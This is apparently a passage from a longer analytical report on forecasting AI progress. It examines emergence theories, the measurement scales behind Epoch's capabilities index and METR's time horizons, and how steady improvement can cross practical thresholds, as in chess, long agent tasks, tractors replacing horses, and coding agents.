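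Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that each piece of text needs a fixed number of skills drawn at random, and that a model's errors on questions about the text closely track its loss above the floor. It takes as given a scaling law in which ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data (about a hundred times the compute) cut the loss above the floor roughly in half.

Suppose that a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a model with ten times the parameters and data makes mistakes on 5%. If we join the texts two at a time, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the double texts, the same rate as the smaller model on single texts. Each double text needs twice as many skills, which we can regard as a random set of pairs. Any guarantee about the smaller model's competence at single skills therefore applies to the larger model's competence at pairs. Another tenfold increase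 in parameters and data extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third extends it to groups of eight.

This fits with the multiplication in the image generator. If two independent skills each fail 5% of the time, a task that needs both fails about 10% of the time. To get the combined task's failure rate down to 5%, a model has to cut its error rate on each skill by about half. If error follows a power law in scale, halving it always takes the same multiple of scale.

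Arora and Goyal's result gives no reason to expect a sudden jump, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". They measure competence as a success rate that can take any value between 0 and 100%. Their guarantees are minimums, so a real model may learn combinations sooner. The guarantees cover *most* skills and combinations, on text like the training data, so a forecaster can't use them to predict whether a model will be able to do one particular task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that this theory and the quantization model both leave open what the basic skills are and how models combine them in practice.

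### When scattered facts join up

In the theories above, a task becomes possible because the model has acquired the task's parts. It may also become possible because facts the model has already learned become connected. In *percolation*, links appear at random in a network, forming many small clusters at first. Past a critical number of links, one cluster suddenly grows to include a large share of the network.

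Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply this to learning which words belong together. Suppose the training text describes men as walking and as stoic, and lawyers as walking. A model can infer that "stoic lawyer" makes sense, because a chain of links connects the two words. If only telephones ring, no chain leads from "lawyer" to "ringing". With E things and K properties linked at random, the theory puts the threshold at about

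√(E × K) links

With 900 things and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Above it, the large cluster grows in proportion to how far the density of links exceeds the threshold density. The curve therefore bends sharply but doesn't jump, and the bend gets sharper as the network gets larger.

The researchers tested this on transformers that learned an artificial language with those numbers of things and properties, divided into ten classes. The models mastered grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, they went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Soon afterwards they got better at unscrambling sentences and writing sentences from given words. The losses on these tasks dropped too, though the total loss fell more smoothly.

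Percolation was the proposed explanation for a later change, when the models began to match things with descriptions that had never been paired with them in training. If each training step adds new links, quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed to reach this point, and the results agreed. The threshold for unscrambling sentences that depend on such descriptions also moved regularly, but quadrupling the number of properties required about eight times as much training, which the theory does not explain. When the researchers doubled the number of things, this threshold became even more sensitive to the number of properties.

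Predicting how a threshold will move when the data change is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterward. But the evidence so far comes from an invented language, and percolation accounts for only one of the two thresholds the researchers tracked as the data changed.

### Does an S-curve show a phase transition?

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) proposes that some emergent abilities are phase transitions and that their scores follow an S-curve with two fitted numbers, a threshold and a sharpness. Across 12 abilities, the S-curve did well in 47 of 48 comparisons. Data complexity accounted for 89% of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics accounted for 76% of the variation in the sharpness. The S-curve's predictions for data outside the fit were four times as accurate as a power law's.

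These results support the S-curve as a description, but they provide little evidence about phase transitions. Any score that rises steadily from near a floor to near a ceiling has to follow some kind of S. A power law doesn't naturally level off at both ends, so an S-curve can easily fit such scores better.

The formula for independent abilities contains nothing resembling a phase transition, yet with ten abilities and p = 1%, an ordinary S-curve drawn against the logarithm of training steps matches it to within about one percentage point throughout. A researcher who had only the scores could report an excellent fit and a precise threshold, even though each ability had arrived separately and by chance. The opposite trends that Wu and Lo found on easy and hard questions can also produce a flat stretch followed by a climb.

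*Phase-Transitional Scaling* also reports a "universal curve collapse", in which results from different architectures fall on a single curve that explains 94% of the variation. This is less informative if the researchers first shifted each curve by its own threshold and stretched it by its own sharpness, because S-curves of this type differ only in those two numbers and become identical once both are adjusted for.

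Physicists define a phase transition more strictly. Krakauer and colleagues explain that it involves a control variable, such as temperature, and an *order parameter*, a measure of structure such as magnetization, which follows a power law near the transition. In percolation, the order parameter is the share of the network in the largest cluster. An ordinary S-curve is smooth everywhere and has no point at which a new structure begins. It could be a phase transition blurred by the limited size of the system, but then the curve should get sharper in larger systems in the way the theory predicts. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* links its curve to percolation and to two other theories, one about networks crossing barriers during training. If all three mechanisms can produce the same curve, the curve can't show which is at work.

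Lubana and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for neural networks. Performance on a task should improve nonlinearly, several tasks should improve at the same time, and the change should coincide with the model learning a structure the tasks share. An S-curve in one task's score is evidence for only the first condition.

Under some theories, there would be no threshold to look for. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* defines emergent intelligence as a model's behavior in the limit of infinite data, parameters and training steps, which real models can only approach.

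If the complexity of the data determines the threshold, *Phase-Transitional Scaling* could help forecasters predict new abilities whether or not those abilities are phase transitions. A useful test would compare its predictions for models released after the forecast with those from the ordinary S-curves that Ruan and colleagues used successfully in 2024.

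## Does "gradual" or "sudden" depend on the scale used to measure progress?

The shape of a progress curve depends partly on the units of its vertical axis. Two popular charts of AI progress show how much this can matter. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The other, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, plots the *time horizon*. This is the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts.

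Many of the same models appear on both charts. The leading models climb in a nearly straight line on the first chart, but on the second, if the axis shows ordinary hours, the line stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Progress would look gradual to someone who saw only the first chart and might look sudden to someone who saw only the second.

### Order, intervals and ratios

Suppose a thermometer has marks numbered 1 to 10 with uneven gaps between them. Its scale is *ordinal*, meaning that it shows which of two rooms is warmer but not by how much. If a room warms steadily, the reading may rise slowly for an hour and then jump where the marks are close together.

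Celsius is an *interval* scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in temperature. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30, and mixing equal amounts of water at 20 and 40 degrees gives water at about 30. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Kelvin is a *ratio* scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the second is about 3.5% higher.

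Calling one model "better" than another requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks them. "Steady", "accelerating" and "a leap" compare the sizes of steps, so they require an interval scale, and "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, since 40 is twice as many as 20, but it may be only an ordinal scale for mathematical ability, because the second 20 questions may be much harder than the first 20.

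### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can cover many years of progress, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The index therefore combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI links them through models that have taken several. It developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

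score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the standard S-curve that forecasters fit to benchmark accuracy, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, model 1 scores 12% and model 2 scores 73%. This puts model 1 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty and model 2 1 unit above it, so they are 3 units apart. On the harder one, model 2 scores 27% and model 3 scores 88%, which also puts them 3 units apart. Model 3 is therefore 6 units above model 1, even though they never took the same test.

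Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Since the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch AI is therefore claiming to have an interval scale, like Celsius.

The assumed S-curve makes the steps equal. The table shows invented scores for five successive models on one benchmark, and the capability each model would have under three different S-curves. The second curve comes from the bell curve. The third approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, so the last few points of a score require a large gain in capability. All three are scaled so that the first step is 1.

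| Model | Score | Capability, standard S-curve | Capability, bell-curve version | Capability, slow-approach version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 95% | 3 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 98% | 4 | 3.4 | 19.9 |

If these models came out a year apart, the same scores would show steady progress under the standard curve, slowing progress under the bell-curve version and accelerating progress under the third. With 41 benchmarks, the choice of curve matters less, because on some of them most models score in the middle range, where the three curves nearly agree. But the index still assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched.

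### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt them against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has a usable time, METR relies on an estimate. AI agents then attempt every task several times. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR, gives the curve that it fits to each agent's results:

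chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds:

chance of success / chance of failure = (h / t)^β

If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the odds of success on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so the 80% time horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, the agent fails short tasks more often, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

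A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

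The assumed curve also affects these results, sometimes oddly. When Barry changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for a few failures on easy tasks, and a gentler slope reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

### One formula behind both charts

The two formulas have the same form, with C in the index corresponding to log h and D to log t. A model series that gains the same amount of C every year therefore multiplies its time horizon by the same factor every year, so the straight chart is close to a logarithm of the exponential one. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 20 points would multiply it by about 16.

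Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same relationship within METR's own data. They estimated the abilities of 26 AIs from their successes and failures, without converting the estimates into hours. When shifted and stretched, the estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons.

If capability is proportional to time horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) was larger than all the AI progress before it. Hardly anyone would describe a minor version change that way. A logarithmic scale avoids this conclusion, but producing a straighter line is not by itself a reason to prefer that scale.

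A better reason may lie in how long people take to do things. A fluent reader of French might finish a page in two minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary needs two hours, but few would call the first person 60 times better at languages. If each small increase in a task's difficulty multiplies the time people need, steadily improving AI will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the exponential will come from how people's time increases with difficulty. But employers pay for labor by the hour, so hours may be a suitable unit for measuring economic value. Even then, Thomas Kwa of METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures may need more human effort to fix.

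More benchmark results can't settle the question. Let g be any function that keeps the models in the same order, and define a new capability C′ = g(C). The formula

score = σ(α(g⁻¹(C′) − D))

predicts exactly the same scores as the original. The original is simpler, because every benchmark then has the same kind of curve, but simplicity doesn't make its steps equal amounts of capability. And even a perfect interval scale for answering test questions might not be one for the ability that the questions are meant to test. Physicists could settle on a temperature scale because theory connects temperature to other measurable things, as in the example of mixing water. No comparable operation shows what lies halfway between two AI models.

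### What survives a change of scale

This argument rules out some common claims about AI progress but leaves many others intact. The table sorts them by whether they stay true under every change of scale that keeps the models in the same order.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Yes |
| One developer reached a given level eight months after another | Yes |
| Performance fell and then rose | Yes |
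| No tested model lies between A and B | Yes |
| The step from A to B was larger than the step from B to C | No |
| B is twice as capable as A | No |
| Progress has been steady, or has gradually accelerated | No |
| The pace doubled at a particular date | Yes, if the new scale is smooth around that level |

Claims about dates and delays are less affected by the choice of scale because everyone measures time the same way. A company doesn't need an interval scale of capability to estimate when a rival will match its current model, and a government doesn't need one to estimate when models will pass a particular test.

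The last row is less obvious. Suppose capability C rises at rate s₁ before some date and s₂ after it. On a new scale, the rates just before and just after that date are g′(C)·s₁ and g′(C)·s₂, where g′(C) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at that level. Both rates are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio is still s₂/s₁. This is why a smooth change of scale can't remove a sharp bend, though it can straighten a gentle one.

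However, a scale can itself create a sharp bend in measured progress, especially where it switches from one set of tests to another. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. Benchmark designers also tend to write tests that separate current models. If the harder tests separate models more finely than the easier ones did, and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach the harder tests. The index and the time horizon could both show this false acceleration.

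Comparing developers would help tell the two explanations apart. If the scale is responsible, each developer's measured progress should speed up when it reaches a certain level, whatever the date. If progress itself changed because of a method that spread quickly, developers should speed up at about the same date, whatever their level.

### Why a tenfold step can be small

METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log t with a flexible curve f, shared by all the AIs:

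log-odds of success = A − β·f(log t)

A is the AI's ability, and the data determine the shape of f. Across 228 tasks, f was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, however long they took people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

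Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 5.0, a 30-minute task 5.5, and a 5-hour task 8.0. A developer whose models gain one unit of ability a year would take six months to get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, then two and a half years to reach 5-hour tasks. The time horizon would leap and then grow more slowly, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

The flexible curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of the researchers' measures, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two approaches gave nearly the same success curves. But no task in the suite takes people more than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line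 should continue for longer tasks. Future time horizons would jump if the curve had another flat stretch there, or stall if it had a steep one.

### What the trends show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several math benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each: a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and five accelerating curves, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, began to appear in 2024. The researchers judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months of results from earlier ones.

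Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The time horizon therefore grew faster than exponentially, because the researchers had already taken its logarithm. If they had used hours instead, even a constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration.

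WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration focus on math and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. These results are consistent with faster progress on checkable tasks and slower progress elsewhere, but they don't rule out a shared flaw in the scales.

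According to METR (2026), its original measurements showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before METR's November 2026 update. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second. The comparison is not exact, because METR has changed its tasks over time and the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

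METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Usefulness is a pass-or-fail measure here, so the designs could be improving even though none passed. These results show that a time horizon can keep doubling on one kind of work while models still fail at another.

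Kwa reports that time horizons in math were similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If every field's horizon doubled at the same rate, such gaps would shift the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests that the rates differ too. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

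Within METR's own tasks, the doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. Kwa gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human times in several ways. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does, and this could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

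### Would human-level AI have an infinite time horizon?

An AI that could do everything people can do should be able to complete tasks of any length. Its chance of success would never fall to 50%, however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. But a horizon that doubles at fixed intervals is always finite. For example, a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of full-time work, in about four and a half years. By this argument, if human-level AI is possible, the time horizon must at some point start to grow faster than exponentially.

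Kwa thinks this is a good argument but warns against using it to predict dates. The table shows why, using an example where the doubling time starts at four months and gets slightly shorter with each doubling.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20.0 months | Never |
| 1% less | 19.6 months | 33 years |
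| 5% less | 18.1 months | 7 years |
| 10% less | 16.4 months | 3 years |

The timing of the first five doublings differs by a few months at most, which is hard to detect given METR's margins of error. But the infinite horizon arrives in about three years, in 33 years, or never, depending on the assumption. Kwa cites a real example, the AI Futures timelines model, in which a similar assumption can move the predicted date of the first fully automated AI coder from 2028 to 2050.

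The argument also depends on what success means for very long tasks. METR calculates task lengths from only successful human attempts. If experts complete only 30% of ten-year projects, an AI as good as the experts would also complete 30%, so its 50% horizon would be finite. Long projects also usually involve other people, while METR's original tasks were all self-contained. Kwa notes that a three-year horizon could mean working for three years with regular feedback from a manager or doing the whole job alone, and that METR had no tasks that would distinguish the two.

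Even an infinite time horizon would not require a leap in ability. Suppose an electric car has a 100 kWh battery, uses 20 kWh an hour, and has solar panels on its roof. If the panels supply 10 kWh an hour, the car can drive for 10 hours. At 18 kWh it can drive for 50 hours, at 19 for 100, and at 20 for as long as the sun shines. The panels improve in small steps while the driving time goes to infinity. The same might happen with an AI agent if it came to correct its mistakes as fast as it made them. This would be a use threshold, since people could assign it work of any length, but a chart of its error correction would show only another small gain.

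### When a break in the trend is evidence of a change in kind

A bend in one chart is weak evidence, because the scale may have caused it. The evidence is stronger if the bend exceeds the margin of error, appears in measures built from different tests, and occurs at about the same date for developers at different levels. To support a qualitative description, forecasters should also need a new variable to account for the bend. A time horizon alone can't identify that variable. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which computed horizons for math and programming problems, treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of how models solve problems.

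The arrival of reasoning models meets some of these conditions. Progress changed pace on three measures, and the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. But the measures cover overlapping subjects, and several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI also notes that within a few months, developers used more computing time to produce answers, relied more on training by trial and error, and had models write out their reasoning. The trend alone can't show which of these changes mattered.

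The way these models work is better evidence of a change in kind. A reasoning model's results depend on how much computing time it gets for each answer, as well as on how its developer trained it. A forecast based only on the scale of training omits the computing time per answer, whether the chart shows a bend or a straight line.

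## Why can steady improvement have sudden effects in the world?

Steady progress on an agreed scale can still affect people suddenly. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gives two examples in his essay "Horses" (December 2025). By his account, engines had been improving for two centuries when 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

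Both examples involve use thresholds, and in both the change was slower than Jones suggests. The examples still help explain how gradual improvement can quickly change what people do. This can happen when a technology overtakes a rival, becomes reliable enough for long chains of steps, or supplies the last missing part of a job.

### Overtaking a fixed rival

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a computer's rating is D points above a person's, its expected share of the points is

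1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The computer gets 90% of the points when D is 400 × log₁₀(9), or 381.7, and 10% when it is that far behind. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 rating points.

| Computer's rating compared with the person's | Computer's expected share of the points | Time from equality, at 50 rating points a year |
|---|---|---|
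| 382 below | 10% | 7.6 years before |
| 200 below | 24% | 4 years before |
| 100 below | 36% | 2 years before |
| Equal | 50% | |
| 100 above | 64% | 2 years after |
| 200 above | 76% | 4 years after |
| 382 above | 90% | 7.6 years after |

A computer that gains 50 rating points a year takes about 15 years to go from scoring 10% against its opponent to scoring 90%. After ten years, it would score only 66%. If "win 90% of games" means outright wins, with the other games drawn, the stronger player scores 95%, and the change takes about 20 years.

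Jones's starting date also looks too late. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program had a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 and passed the best human in 2006, when it was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. At 50 points a year, the best program would have had about 2600 in 2000. To take 90% of the points from it, a person would have needed a rating of about 2980, which is above the human record of 2882. This comparison is rough because Elo ratings are strictly comparable only among players who compete with one another, and the programs' ratings come from a Swedish list based on games between programs.

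That list helps explain why Jones's decade might have seemed so fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. A strong new program arrived just as the testers moved some programs to faster computers. Computers had been getting faster all along, so part of the jump only reflects when the testers upgraded.

The computer's share of the points never rises by more than about 7 percentage points in a single year of steady progress. The change is much sharper if people care only about which player is better overall. Suppose a computer and a person play a match of 101 games, with no draws. A computer rated 50 points below the person wins the match about 7% of the time, and one rated 50 points above wins it about 93% of the time. The computer takes two years to improve from the lower rating to the higher one. An employer who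 will buy whichever of two options is better on the whole is in a similar position, since a small average advantage can decide the entire purchase.

The calculation assumes that the rival does not improve. Top chess players learn from programs, but the highest human rating rose by only 31 points after 2006, while the best program gained over 650 by 2020. In other fields, such as computer security, people can use AI to defend themselves against AI, so an attacking AI could take longer to overtake the defenders or never overtake them.

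### Long chains of steps

Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the longest chain it can complete half the time has

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps

This is the exact-match formula again, but here the steep climb comes from the job itself and not from a choice of scoring rule.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
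|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete in a row at a given success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps.

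For a job of fixed length, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls by a factor of about 22. That takes about four and a half halvings, whether the job has a hundred steps or a thousand. If errors halved every seven months, the rate at which METR's time horizon originally doubled, this rise would take about two and a half years. If they halved every four months, it would take about a year and a half.

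The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant by giving models a list that matched common words with numbers, then naming one word at a time and asking for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per word, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

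The models' accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. When the record contained only correct answers, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on the 100th word, but smaller models had got worse, so length alone was a problem for small models. When the record contained wrong answers, even the large models made more mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

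Self-conditioning matters only when an agent can repair its mistakes, because it makes the agent less reliable just when a repair is needed. If one mistake ruins the job, the job has already failed before self-conditioning starts. The researchers also read failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though such judgments are subjective.

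Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also helped when the researchers gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If p, the accuracy per step, were constant, it would be 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 99.99% for GPT-5, a difference that hardly any single-step test could detect.

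The experiment therefore supports two explanations of sudden gains. Among models that already reason, a tiny improvement per step may be enough to make the chain five times as long. But the leap from V3 to R1 came from a new way of working. Adding up numbers is far simpler than most jobs, so success at it doesn't guarantee success at long real-world tasks.

### The last missing part

An AI may be able to do most parts of a job long before anyone can hand it the whole job. Tractors replaced farm horses in a similar way, though more slowly than Jones suggests. The counts below come from *Horses and Mules*, a table in the 1959 US Census of Agriculture.

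| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous row | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −4.7 million | −61% |

The number fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by almost 90%. The decline was steady, at around 5 or 6 million animals a decade. The percentage decline per decade grew mainly because fewer animals were left. These counts leave out horses that didn't live on farms.

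Better engines were only one reason tractors replaced horses. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, point out that the quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then changed little, but tractors spread faster after 1940. They put more weight on farm wages, which halved between 1930 and 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more human labor than tractors did, so higher wages raised the relative cost of using them. Cars also replaced some horses. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, adds that small farms were merging into larger ones, partly because farmers could find jobs elsewhere. The quality a tractor needed to be worth buying therefore changed with the economy.

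The kind of work a tractor could do also mattered. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study that found ordinary tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn, because they sat too low to pass through growing corn without crushing it. The remaining work on a corn farm took four to six horses, and five or six could run the entire farm. A tractor would have replaced two horses at most, so corn farmers had little reason to buy one.

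In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels that could work in corn as well as grain. Other manufacturers copied it, and by 1940 general-purpose models made up over 90% of the four leading firms' tractors. Once a tractor could do the remaining 62% of the work, a farmer could sell all the horses. Mechanizing only some of the work had saved little, so mechanizing the rest brought a large gain.

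Many office jobs are easier to divide. If AI takes over a share f of the hours in a job and adds little time of its own, one person can do 1/(1 − f) times as much work. At 50% the person does twice as much, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the person's output, just as going from 0% to 50% does. At 100%, the job no longer needs a person, and the employer faces a different decision.

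Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick gives smaller examples in *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024). Digital cameras served a niche market until their pictures were about as sharp as a typical Polaroid's, and then took over within a couple of years. When Mollick asked GPT-4 to graph data from an old PDF, it made too many mistakes to be useful. After GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same kind of task almost flawlessly, he decided to use AI for it from then on.

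Mollick also warns against mistaking one threshold for another. An AI system that makes realistic video may still give a film director too little control over the images to replace a film crew. Because these thresholds depend on how people work, benchmarks often don't reveal them. He admits that he judges many of them by experience and impression.

### Did coding agents cross a threshold in November 2025?

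To take over a programming task, an agent has to understand the request, find the right files, change them, test the result and notice its mistakes. In early 2025, agents could do much of this, but one error often led to others, and using agents did not speed up experienced developers. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, the program in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Many programmers called the combination a step change. They said coding agents had gone from somewhat useful in February to transforming the work nine months later, although each model was an ordinary improvement on the last.

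Carlini's compiler project partly supports this, because Opus 4.5 did much better than earlier models. But only Opus 4.6, in February 2026, completed the project. The date therefore depends on the task, and November is at best the month when agents became good enough for many common tasks.

METR's measurements neither confirm nor rule out a jump in ability, because the margin of error for Opus 4.5's time horizon is so wide. But the claim doesn't require a jump, since a use threshold can lie anywhere on a smooth curve. The weakness of the programmers' reports is that somebody who gave up on agents in the spring and tried again in November would have experienced months of gradual progress as a leap.

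Better tools around the model could also cause sudden effects. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and automatic tests catch nine out of ten of its errors in time for it to fix them. Only one step in a thousand is then left with an error, and the longest task the model can complete about half the time grows from 69 steps to 693, with no change in the model.

However, METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and its own test software and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that Claude Code had no special advantage on METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained. It is weaker evidence about everyday work, where a programmer has to follow what the agent is doing and step in. Mollick gives an example of how much convenience can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "artifacts", small programs that the model writes and runs for the user, could do less than a feature GPT-4 had offered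 for over a year, but they were faster and easier to use. For Mollick, that was enough to cross a threshold.

### Why the overall effect can still be gradual

Even when a technology is good enough, people need time to adopt it. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations in which the rise from 10% to 90% adoption usually took 15 to 30 years. Hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, and steam locomotives took 54. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, by Olmstead and Rhode, describes a long period when American farms used horses and tractors side by side, largely because early tractors could do only some of the work.

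Software can spread faster, since a customer who already uses a model can switch to a better one without buying a machine. Jones used to answer technical questions from new employees at Anthropic. Six months after Claude became able to answer some of them, he was getting 80% fewer. But an AI company is probably among the quickest places to adopt AI, and each question was a small job that employees could hand over separately.

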